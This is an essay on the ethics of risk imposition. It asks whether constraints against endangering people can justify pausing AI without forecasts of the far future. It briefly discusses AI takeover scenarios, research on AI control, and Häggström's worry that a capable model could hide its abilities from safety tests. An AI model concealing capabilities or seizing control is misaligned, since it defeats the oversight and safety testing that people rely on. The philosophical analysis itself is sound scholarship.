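# Whether duties not to impose risk can justify restraining AI development without long-run forecasts

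## The argument and the ideas it uses

Most people think it wrong to expose others to a serious risk of death without asking them, even if nobody ends up hurt. Some critics of the AI industry apply this judgement to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These critics argue that the companies are risking the lives of everyone on Earth without their agreement, and should stop until they can show that the danger is small. The better-known moral case for slowing AI instead appeals to the enormous value that the far future might hold and that a catastrophe would destroy.

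*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2025), begins with a passenger riding in the back of a taxi with two close relatives. The taxi nears a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because jumping would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

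Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5. Altman too was pursuing something useful at the risk of something far worse, namely an AI system taking control of the world from humans and perhaps killing them all. Häggström thinks three differences make Altman's duty to hold back stronger than the driver's. The taxi passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for AI. The stakes are vastly larger, with eight billion lives at risk instead of four. The driver also at least asked, which Altman did not. The point about stakes is less clear than the other two, because the possible benefits of AI are also far larger than five minutes saved in traffic.

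Häggström argues that a takeover by superhuman AI is a real possibility, then asks what chance of human extinction would be low enough to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%. Häggström names no figure, but he thinks it should be far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He also warns that setting a limit for each model separately lets the risk accumulate over many releases. He finds medical-style informed consent unworkable here because giving every person a veto would stop any large project, so he asks for a democratic mandate instead. The companies' safety tests do not reassure him, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a clever enough model could hide what it can do. He puts the burden of proof on developers, who he thinks have not met it. He wants them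 to stop but doubts that they will, so he also wants strict regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements.

Häggström deliberately leaves out the far future. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting future generations, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, raises that to ten billion. He has some sympathy for this way of counting, but he has come to see it as an "impractical detour". Decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply very small probabilities by very large numbers, and other critics object to counting hypothetical lives at all. Häggström asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill the people alive today by 2030.

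### Outcomes, constraints and two kinds of estimate

The taxi case is persuasive, but it does not show which moral principle makes the jump wrong. A 1% chance of four deaths is an average of 0.04 deaths, and nobody would accept that to save five minutes, so simply weighing the outcomes is enough to rule out the jump.

With a small change to the case, the principles lead to different verdicts. Suppose the taxi also carries a donor heart, and arriving five minutes sooner raises a patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The jump now causes 0.04 deaths on average and prevents 0.1. If only outcomes count, the driver should jump. Many people would still insist that the driver may not do this to passengers who have refused or were never asked.

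Consequentialism is the view that only the value of outcomes decides what one ought to do, so it favours the jump in the changed case, at least if the story has no further effects. On nonconsequentialist views, other things matter too. Many of these views include constraints, which are moral rules against treating people in certain ways, even when doing so would produce somewhat better results. The constraint relevant to AI is against risk imposition, which means raising other people's chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. Critics use this constraint to demand restraint, which means slowing, limiting or halting the development of more capable AI, whether developers do this themselves or others make them.

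To apply a constraint on imposing risk, someone still has to estimate whether a danger exists and roughly how large it is. A near-term risk estimate is enough for this. It gives the chance that an act kills or disempowers people alive now. Häggström's double-digit percentage is one example. Another is the range of 10 to 25% that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave in 2023, which Häggström quotes. A long-run forecast is far more ambitious, because it estimates how an act changes the total value of the far future.

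Answering the near-term question can leave the long-run question open. If everyone knew for certain that a ten-year pause on AI would cut the chance of human extinction this century from 10% to 5%, that would settle the near-term question about extinction. The long-run question would still depend on what humans would do with the next million years, what AI systems would do in their place, and how good or bad each future would be.

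### Why the usual case for delay needs a long-run forecast

People who favor delaying AI usually try to answer this harder question. They argue that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, and that delay makes one less likely by giving researchers and governments time to make AI safer. The future could be so large that even a slight reduction in the chance of catastrophe outweighs whatever people lose by waiting. This reasoning is common among longtermists, who give great moral weight to effects on the far future, and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

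Some effective altruists object that the case for delay implicitly relies on something other than impartial concern for well-being. Unlike an asteroid that sterilised the Earth, an AI takeover might leave behind a civilisation run by AI systems, whose experiences might matter as much as human ones. A strict utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total well-being regardless of species, therefore needs a further premise to count human extinction as the loss of the future. That premise might be that AI systems would lack consciousness, or that they would care less than humans about the well-being of others. Either could be true, but advocates of delay seldom argue for either at length, and without such a premise their case seems to rest on attachment to the human species.

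Someone who appeals to a constraint doesn't need to answer this objection, because killing eight billion people wrongs them whoever inherits the planet. A related but harder objection is that delay postpones medical advances that could save people alive today, so those who think the extinction risk is low may have selfish reasons to want AI sooner. Some of the people who bear the risk would receive this benefit, and a defender of the constraint has to explain why that doesn't excuse the developers.

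More generally, perhaps nobody can make long-run forecasts. If so, the usual argument for delaying AI development fails, and so does the opposite argument for speeding it up, because both rely on such forecasts.

### From Lenman to unawareness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that the consequences of any act continue indefinitely, that the person acting can foresee almost none of them, and that consequentialism therefore fails to guide anyone. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the worry with the story of Johann Kühberger, who as a boy is said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

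Even small acts can have such effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of stopping to help. We cannot assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If there are *n* independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of *n*.

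Greaves nevertheless thinks cases like this are harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. A reasonable person gives the two stories the same probability, so they cancel out when we compare the acts' expected values. (An act's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, disputes that these easy cases form a separate class and argues the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

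Cluelessness means having no non-arbitrary grounds to say that one act's total consequences are better than, worse than or equal to another's. Greaves worries mainly about what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on each side that do not mirror one another, and no agreed way to weigh them. For example, bednets against malaria save children's lives, which may enlarge the population, or may shrink it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may strain the environment or speed up invention.

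Mogensen makes the idea more exact by suggesting that, when evidence is this thin, a rational person's beliefs may correspond to a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence. Under the maximality rule, the person prefers act *A* to act *B* only if *A* has the higher expected value under every function in the set. On this rule, someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer a malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. Mogensen does not insist on the rule, and he is inclined to think that the malaria charity is better, but he knows of no decision theory that reaches this conclusion without understating how uncertain everyone is.

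Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) extends the conclusion to every choice anyone faces. He first developed the argument in a series of posts in 2025, and the June 2026 restatement divides it into three premises.

The first is that a person is justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences across the cosmos, would give the preferred act the higher expected value. It is not enough for the act to look good by some rule of thumb.

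The second premise links coarse understanding to incomparability. Someone who understands the possible consequences of two acts only in vague outline has no reason to expect that their idealised self would rank the first act higher than the second, lower, or exactly equal. With this premise, DiGiovanni rejects both the use of a single precise number for expected value in such cases and the weaker view that one should always make a best guess about which act is better.

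The third premise is that everyone's understanding is this coarse, which DiGiovanni attributes to "unawareness". Some possible futures have never occurred to anyone. People group others under broad names such as "misaligned AI takes over", which covers a wide range of worlds, from one in which an AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips to one in which it leaves humans a share. The futures people think of are also not a representative sample, since they depend on what people find interesting and whom they happen to talk to.

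If all three premises hold, nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other.

### What this means for a pause

A pause on AI development is a natural test case. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an essay replying to DiGiovanni, describes two ways it could go. In the first, safety researchers and lawmakers have time to catch up, and the systems that eventually shape the long-run future have goals that humans can live with. In the second, only the careful developers stop. Reckless developers carry on while the careful ones' unreleased work piles up. When the pause ends, that work is released all at once, with less time to handle it than steady progress would have allowed. The second path could easily leave the far future in worse hands than no pause at all.

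DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives a numerical example about a different measure, research on AI control (methods for keeping AI systems in check even if their goals are bad). He divides the future into four kinds: rogue AI fixes its values in place, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. Suppose control research makes the rogue future 2 percentage points less likely, the benevolent one 1 point more likely, the malevolent one 0.1 points more likely and the remainder 0.9 points more likely. Let the rogue future have a value of 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and the remainder zero. If a benevolent human future is worth 2.0, the research changes total value by

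−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = +0.0058.

If a benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the same calculation gives −0.0122. The research is equally effective in both cases, and only the value of the future it leads to has changed. In other rows of his table, the sign changes because the research backfires, for instance by making companies complacent.

DiGiovanni admits that he made the numbers up. He sees no evidence that would justify narrower ranges and thinks inventing them would only hide the problem. Others think ranges like his allow for far too much pessimism. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities would make work on AI risk look nearly worthless. This disagreement is hard to resolve because it depends on how much weight to give to considerations that nobody has yet discovered.

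Such a range is different from a value of zero. Suppose that, across all the defensible probability functions, the advantage of a pause over no pause runs from −5 to +3 in some unit of value. Now add a known benefit worth 1, such as lives that the pause would save this decade. If the advantage had been exactly zero, the extra benefit would make the pause better. With the range, the advantage now runs from −4 to +4, which still doesn't settle which option is better. On Mogensen's definitions, a person is indifferent between two acts only if their expected values are equal under every function in the set. Greaves makes a similar point with Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good meals when it could reasonably pick either. Someone who knows that two options are equally good can toss a coin without unease, but someone deciding whether to halt AI for the sake of the next million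 years doesn't know this.

Because the options are not tied in their effects on the far future, a consequentialist cannot set those effects aside and let the lives of people now alive settle the question.

### The reply from best guesses

Some critics of the argument answer that people have to act anyway, and should act on their best guess. In their view, choosing either a pause or no pause is in effect a bet on that option, even for someone who refuses to estimate the odds.

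Elga (2010), in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, supports this reply with a formal argument that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. His central example, as Mogensen presents it, involves two bets on the same event, offered in quick succession. The first pays $15 if the event does not happen and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet a person with a wide enough range of probabilities for the event may, under the maximality rule, turn down both bets and so miss out on a certain $5.

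In reply, DiGiovanni draws on his earlier post *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), which defends suspending judgment in some cases instead of calling one outcome more likely, less likely or equally likely. He objects that precise probabilities are arbitrary, since nothing favours one number over the many close to it. He also argues that having to choose does not show that someone has an impartial reason for their choice. He adds that arguments from sure losses depend on a principle about sequences of choices that he finds much less plausible than his own first premise.

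Even if Elga is right, the reply is not enough to support either advocates or opponents of a pause. To avoid the sure loss, a person only needs to settle on some consistent set of probabilities. One person's probabilities can favour a pause and another's can favour speed, and neither person will ever pass up the free $5, so consistency alone does not settle which of them is right.

A better version of the reply appeals to track records. Skilled forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, so perhaps their hunches about the far future carry some information too. DiGiovanni grants that this is weak evidence for trusting such hunches. But he points out that there may be biases in which hypotheses occur to people, and that we can't directly check whether judgements about total consequences are right. He thinks it is unclear how to weigh these considerations against each other.

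Greaves points out that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also involves strong, conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people manage without despair. If cluelessness threatens those choices too, the diagnosis may be wrong. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday matters people both understand the causes at work and have a record of success in similar cases, so filling in the details slightly differently would not reverse the decision. He thinks neither condition holds for the value of the whole future.

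One reply that avoids guessing is to treat all the unknown effects as if they cancelled out. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), concedes that this assumption cannot be defended independently, but argues that practical reasoning would be impossible without it. DiGiovanni objects that each newly discovered consideration should change our view of those still undiscovered, so we cannot keep assuming that they cancel out. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* instead proposes comparing the worst outcome of each option, but finds that this method also ends in a tie when applied to a pause in AI development.

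The dispute remains unsettled, and DiGiovanni regards his first premise and his case against best guesses as the parts most in need of scrutiny. His conclusion covers only impartial altruism and other value systems with very broad scope. He says that rules such as avoiding dishonesty, or virtues such as compassion, can still guide people, and a rule against imposing deadly risks seems to be a similar case. Some go further and suggest that a person unsure which moral view is right may set aside a view that cannot compare the options and follow the others, an idea called metanormative bracketing. But Greaves cautions that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so having constraints is not enough for a theory to escape cluelessness.

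### The argument in steps

The argument below is this report's reconstruction. Häggström supplies much of the material, but he does not present it as an argument from constraints, and he gives expected deaths serious weight alongside consent. DiGiovanni does not make such an argument.

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people without their consent, unless an exception applies.
2. No exception covers the risk of catastrophe from AI.
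3. AI developers are imposing such a risk.
4. So they must stop until someone has shown that the risk is small.
5. Other people, governments above all, may make them stop, or even should.
6. None of these steps needs a long-run forecast.

The first step is a moral claim, and it has to permit driving, surgery and many other activities that endanger people. The second raises most of the philosophical questions, since consent, large benefits and very low probabilities may each be exceptions. The third is plainly empirical and depends on an estimate of near-term risk. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion can accept the rest of the argument and still see no reason for anyone to stop developing AI.

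The fourth step places the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot meet it merely by doubting the critics' estimates. This matters a lot when nobody has reliable figures. The fifth step does not follow from the fourth alone, because a person can have a duty that nobody else is entitled to enforce. The sixth is a claim about the other five, and it fails if any of them depends on the far future. This could happen, for example, if a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake and the far future counts towards the stakes.

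## What makes it wrong to impose a risk

If an AI system killed everyone, it would be obvious why building it was wrong. It is less obvious that a company wrongs anybody when it takes that risk and the system turns out to be harmless, so this is the case that tests the first step of the argument.

Philosophers usually approach the question of what makes imposing a risk wrong through a smaller example. A woman enters her sleeping housemate's bedroom, puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the housemate's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the housemate never learns what happened, so she suffers no fear or distress. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in "Imposing Risks" (1986), calls this kind of case pure risk imposition. Almost everyone agrees that the shooter acted wrongly, and Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*,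 lists signs that she also violated the housemate's rights: a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop her, the state could justifiably punish her afterwards, and no amount of fun could justify what she did.

Most writers on the subject look for a principle between two extremes: a right against all exposure to risk, and a rule permitting any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms. The first is too strict because it would forbid almost every activity, since driving, cooking and building all endanger somebody. The second is too permissive because it would allow danger to be concentrated on a few people for the sake of small gains to many others.

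### Risk as a harm

One proposal is that the risk itself harmed the sleeper. Finkelstein (2003) defends this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* on the grounds that people want not to be at risk. Her view would be useful if true, because morality and law already have detailed rules about harm. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that being at risk is in itself a loss of well-being from the claim that it is only contingently one. Only the first claim can explain how the risk harmed a sleeper who never finds out about it.

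Most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid what it might lead to, which is a problem for the desire-based account. Someone may want snow in the mountains so that he can ski, but if it snows and he never gets to ski, the snow has done him no good. The sleeper's desire seems similar. She wants no gun at her head because she doesn't want to be shot, and she wasn't shot. A few people may hate risk for its own sake, but the account would then imply that the shooter harms them and not their neighbours, although it is plainly wrong to do this to either. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the account against its critics but acknowledges that it is unpopular.

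A more damaging objection applies no matter why one calls risk a harm. Suppose one person faces a 50% chance of electrocution and another a 25% chance, and that electrocution is a harm of 100. If risk is itself a harm in proportion to its probability, the first person suffers a harm of 50 from the risk alone and the second 25. If both are then electrocuted, their total harms are 150 and 125, although they received the same shock.

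Finkelstein replies that the final injury absorbs the harm of the risk, which brings both totals back to 100. But then the shock leaves the first person only 50 worse off than if she had escaped it, and the second person 75 worse off. This makes the size of an injury depend on how likely it was beforehand, which is hard to believe.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe asks where such a harm could be found. If the risk is only a degree of belief in the shooter's mind, it cannot set back anyone else's interests. If it is a fact about the world, it should start to do harm at some particular time. Rowe imagines a machine that draws from twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at an unsuspecting man if number 13 comes up. The harm would presumably begin when someone presses the start button. Yet if a perfect predictor could already tell that number 13 would not come up, a guardian of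 the man's interests would pay nothing to remove the risk.

Stefánsson answers in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that the relevant probability is the one an ideal reasoner would assign after learning all the relevant facts. This probability is not just someone's belief, so it can interfere with a person's interests much as a dangerous temperature can. If a perfect prediction is possible, the man in Rowe's example was never at risk, so there is no harm to explain.

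This meets Rowe's objections, but it makes the account less useful for the roulette case. Once the cylinder has stopped, the bullet's position is settled. An ideal reasoner who knew the chamber was empty would say that the sleeper was in no danger when her housemate pulled the trigger, yet a bystander should have prevented the housemate from pulling it. Something similar may be true of an AI system whose training has already fixed how it will behave, in ways nobody can yet detect. Whether it is wrong to impose a risk seems to depend on what the person acting had reason to believe.

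John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that imposing a risk harms people by reducing their autonomy. An autonomous life requires a decent range of worthwhile options, and a risk removes some of them. Oberdiek compares it to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps on it, people have lost the safe option of walking there. This account fits a polluted river or a minefield well. It doesn't fit a case where someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman and the gun doesn't fire. She was not choosing anything, and her options the next morning were the same as before. The shooter risked taking away all her options but didn't actually remove any. The account also does little to explain why it would be just as wrong to do this to a baby, who has no autonomy to lose.

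Adriana Placani suggests that some risks harm people's dignity by denying their status as agents. The shooter does treat the sleeper with contempt. But her act seems contemptuous because she already had a duty to the sleeper not to do it, so the contempt doesn't seem to explain where that duty comes from.

### A right against risk

Perhaps, then, the shooter violated a right without doing any harm. Robert Nozick raises a difficulty for this idea in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asks how slight the probability of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate someone's rights (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*). If any probability is enough, making toast violates the neighbours' rights, because the toaster has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills them.

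Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid the problem of paralysis. One is to set a threshold, so that only fairly high risks violate rights. The other is to say that every risk infringes a right, but that people may infringe rights when they have good enough reason.

Smith gives two counterexamples to the threshold. In one, the threshold is one in 500,000, and the shooter picks her revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. But it would still be right to stop her, and she would still deserve punishment.

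In the other counterexample, from David McCarthy, a man wants to dump a toxic chemical. If he uses the pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he uses the river, each of a million people downstream faces a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those figures would forbid dumping in the pond and permit dumping in the river, although dumping in the river is far more likely to hurt somebody. If the million risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is about 63%.

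In "Rights, Explanation, and Risks" (1997), McCarthy concludes that there should be no threshold. Using the river then infringes a million rights and using the pond only one, so his view correctly counts using the river as worse. To avoid the conclusion that making toast is wrong, he points out that people may sometimes infringe rights. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine without asking if this is the only way to survive. Similarly, everyday risks are permissible if there are strong enough reasons for taking them.

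But the reasons for making toast are trivial, so the right it infringes would have to be even more trivial. It is also unclear how McCarthy can distinguish making toast from playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers. He appeals to intention, because the roulette player intends to impose a risk while the cook only foresees one. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken and whose friend offers him toast if he will play the 100,000-revolver game on a neighbour. The man wants only the toast and doesn't care about imposing a risk, but his act is hardly better than playing for the thrill of it.

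Smith's own solution is to change the idea of risk to consider how much special explanation a death would need, as well as how probable it is. If the sleeper died, no special explanation would be needed, since the bullet had to be somewhere and it was no stranger for it to be in that chamber than in any other. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, people would look for faulty wiring, a gas leak or a broken alarm. Smith proposes a right against acts that have someone's harm among their fairly normal outcomes. Roulette violates this right however many revolvers are involved, while making toast does not. Smith admits that this does not fully explain why people have such a right. He tentatively suggests that the person acting is fully responsible for a death that needs no special explanation.

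A simpler view needs no separate right against risk. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar starts from the ordinary duty not to harm people and argues that, when someone doesn't know what will happen, a moral reason should count in proportion to the probability that it applies. The reason against killing the sleeper therefore counts at one-sixth of its full strength, which easily outweighs a moment's entertainment. These reasons can include constraints that a person must respect even when breaking one would prevent others from breaking more, so Lazar does not think his view turns morality into a calculation of consequences.

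This explains very well why the shooter acted wrongly given what she knew. It leaves unclear whether she wronged the sleeper, since she never breached her duty not to kill. Lazar does say that taking a bigger chance of breaching a duty to someone shows them greater disrespect, but he uses this to explain why some breaches are worse than others. The gap may not matter much for an argument about AI developers, because a person deciding whether to go ahead wants to know first whether the act is permissible, and only later whom it would wrong.

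### Justifying the risk to each person

The remaining answer centers on the sleeper's own point of view. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The sleeper could reasonably reject a principle that lets people play roulette on her for fun. James Lenman, whose argument about unforeseeable consequences started the debate over cluelessness, considered how this theory should deal with risk in "Contractualism and Risk Imposition" (2008).

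It is hard to say what people object to when a risk is imposed on them. On an ex ante view, they object to their prospects beforehand, and on an ex post view, to what finally happens to them. Suppose officials must choose between two ways of disposing of a poison. One will certainly kill Ana. The other will kill exactly one of a million people, each equally likely to be the victim, and nobody can find out in advance who it will be.

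On the ex ante view, Ana has the strongest complaint. If certain death counts as a complaint of 1,000,000, each person in the crowd has a complaint of 1, so the officials should spare Ana. On the ex post view, someone in the crowd will die if the officials spare Ana, and that person's complaint is also 1,000,000, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

Frick (2015), among others, defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. The view makes sense of the many public projects that improve everyone's prospects even though they will probably kill somebody. It also has some very unwelcome results, as a case from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* illustrates. A hazard must be released either over Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose his leg, or over California, where forty million people will each face a small risk of death. If the individual risk is small enough, Bob's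 complaint about the certain loss of his leg is stronger than any Californian's, so the ex ante view favours California, even if one Californian is sure to die. The verdict would reverse if someone discovered that Californian's name, even though this would not change how many people die or how badly they fare.

Ex post views avoid this, but they make it hard to justify useful activities. If a road network is sure to kill someone eventually, that person's complaint seems stronger than anyone's complaint about longer journeys. Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) takes this problem seriously but defends the ex post view as tenable. Pure risk is also a problem for the view, because the sleeper is unhurt. A defender has to appeal instead to the general practice, under which one sleeper in six would die.

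Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they bear, so the unhurt sleeper also has a complaint. Compensation might also soften the conflict for ordinary risks, though Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists often cannot explain why victims are owed any. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

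The ex ante and ex post views give different answers about Ana and the crowd, but they nearly agree when everyone would die at once. Suppose each of eight billion people has a 10% chance of dying. If the chances are independent, about 800 million people will almost certainly die. If the danger is a single AI takeover that kills either everyone or no one, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. The ex ante view treats these cases alike because each person's prospects are the same in both. On the ex post view, independent risks make it almost certain that someone will have the full complaint of a person who has died, while the takeover has only a 10% chance of producing such complaints. If ex post contractualists discount those complaints by their probability, each is worth 10% of a death, the same as on the ex ante view.

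They also share a weakness if they compare only the strongest individual complaints without adding them up. Suppose officials can either remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers die or save a hundred Texans from certain death. Helping New York would prevent 800 deaths on average, compared with 100 for helping Texas. But each Texan has a far stronger individual claim than any New Yorker, so these views favor helping Texas. By the same reasoning, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is no harder to justify than a 10% chance of killing one. Anyone who thinks the larger number makes the risk worse must give some weight to how many people are at risk.

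### What human extinction adds

For many longtermists, the number of future people matters most. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates this concern from concern about the killing itself by distinguishing Being Extinct from Going Extinct. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity dies out, including any suffering and early death, and Being Extinct is the condition afterwards, in which there are no more people. The distinction resembles that between dying and being dead, since a person can dread either without dreading the other.

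On what Torres calls further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad in itself, for instance because it cuts off future happiness, art or science. Derek Parfit held that the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it is much greater than the difference between peace and losing 99%.

Torres mostly favours the opposite position, an equivalence view, which holds that extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct is bad. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could disappear without anything bad happening. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought such a universal refusal would be the greatest conceivable crime. If a superintelligent AI system violently killed everyone, equivalence theorists would call it the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have more victims. Torres adds that it might involve a kind of despair that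 other disasters do not, since people could no longer reassure each other that it isn't the end of the world.

Most of this concerns what would be bad, but Torres also describes a version about what would be wrong. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that, for a contractualist like Scanlon, causing extinction is not wrong if it does not affect people's interests against their will. Killing everyone obviously does not meet that condition. The victims are the ones with a complaint, and it does not depend on who would have lived a million years later.

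This is why someone who holds an equivalence view can condemn a killing of this kind without a long-run forecast. On this view, Going Extinct would be terrible because of what would happen to the people alive at the time, whether the lost future would have been wonderful, miserable or impossible to assess. The verdict also doesn't depend on how one defines extinction. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By that definition, a takeover by such systems might not count as human extinction, but it would still kill eight billion people.

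An equivalence theorist can still have reason to think about the far future, because later generations will exist if humanity survives, and their lives could go badly. To leave those generations aside, a critic of the developers needs both a constraint against killing or endangering people and Torres's account of what extinction would take from them.

One critic doubts that Torres has added much to the common belief that killing everyone would be extremely bad. He also complains that Torres reviews the literature thinly and groups very different thinkers under one label. His more relevant objection is that Torres asks readers to imagine a superintelligence that can kill everyone, which may distract them from threats with better evidence. Torres, who is sceptical of predictions that AI will destroy humanity, would accept part of this objection. The distinction between Going Extinct and Being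 Extinct still holds, because it applies to an asteroid or a pandemic as much as to AI. But agreeing that it would be wrong to kill everyone does not show that any company is risking it.

How much a critic has to prove depends on what makes it wrong to impose a risk. If risk is itself a harm, or if every risk infringes a right, the probability of a given catastrophe is enough to show that a developer has done something to people that needs defending. The same is true if people have a right only against risks above a fixed threshold and the probability exceeds it. Oberdiek's account also requires that people have lost worthwhile options, and Smith's that the catastrophe would be a fairly normal result of the developer's actions. For McCarthy, the probability shows only that a right has been infringed, and the developer's reasons determine whether the infringement is permissible. Lazar likewise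 weighs the chance of harm against the reasons for acting. Contractualists ask from the start whether the developer could justify the risk to each person, so a 5% chance of death might be wrong when imposed for profit but permissible when it is the only way to save the same people from something worse.

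## Forbidding catastrophic risks without forbidding ordinary ones

Driving, cooking and even coughing on a bus all put other people in some danger. If it were always wrong to raise other people's chance of dying, hardly anyone could get through a day without doing wrong. This is the objection from everyday paralysis. (A separate objection, long-run paralysis, concerns the unforeseeable effects of our acts on later people.)

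In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses this objection to argue that people who oppose advanced AI on grounds of duty can hardly avoid hypocrisy. Developing AI only risks killing people, and so does driving to work. Even someone who plays outside might catch the disease that wipes out humanity. Decker concludes that a risk of death cannot settle the matter, and that anyone who goes on to argue about the numbers has conceded that consequentialism is right.

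Decker is right about the flat ban, but his last step doesn't follow. In the case of the taxi carrying a donor heart, jumping the bridge causes 0.04 deaths on average and prevents 0.1. Someone who holds that reasons against killing are ten times as strong as reasons to save would weigh the jump as 0.4 against 0.1 and conclude that the driver must not jump. If the chance of a crash were only one in 10,000, the figures would be 0.004 against 0.1, and the driver could go ahead. This person uses numbers throughout but still disagrees with a consequentialist, who would say that the driver should jump in the original case.

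Decker's challenge is still serious. Critics of AI developers need a rule that lets people drive and cook but stops companies from gambling with everyone's lives. They also need a reason for the rule other than that it gives this result.

### Thresholds and the two skiers

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the options for someone who believes that a certain kind of act is wrong however much good it would do. If the slightest chance of doing such an act makes a choice wrong, then almost every choice is wrong, because almost anything a person does might, for example, break a promise they have forgotten making. If only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies, because people are almost never certain. The remaining option is a risk threshold, a probability of harm below which the prohibition does not apply.

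A risk threshold can easily permit everyday activities. Häggström says he wouldn't object to a traffic manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. He thinks even crossing a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He also wouldn't worry about a new AI model with a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

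It is much harder to say where the threshold should be. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how an act could be entirely innocent at a 27% chance of wrongdoing and strictly forbidden at 28%. He then tries to derive a threshold instead of just picking one. In his example, a man has tickets to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise is better than any morally neutral act, and that breaking one is worse. From best to worst, the possible results are then:

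1. he paints and keeps a promise;
2. he goes to the game, having promised nothing;
3. he paints, having promised nothing;
4. he goes to the game and breaks a promise.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that he promised. Painting then has a 50% chance of the best result, while the game has no chance of it. Each has a 50% chance of doing at least as well as the second-best result. Painting is certain to do at least as well as the third-best, while the game has only a 50% chance. Painting is therefore at least as likely as the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach some of them. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it is hard to see what reason anyone could have for choosing the dominated option. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, the game becomes slightly more likely than painting to do at least as well as the second-best result, so painting no longer dominates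 and the threshold is one half.

A threshold of one half may be reasonable for promises, but it is far too high for killing. Tarsney accepts that a judge should worry about a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and he leaves room for stricter rules that rest on other grounds. But his argument alone would not prohibit a company from taking a 49% chance of killing everyone. Any fixed probability threshold also treats a 1% chance of killing one person the same as a 1% chance of killing eight billion.

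*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raises the main technical problem for thresholds. (This is Michael Smith, not the Smith who proposed a right against "fairly normal" harms.) In its example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You believe that you ought to kill deliberate attackers to protect their victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. You can't tell whether these skiers are endangering people deliberately or innocently.

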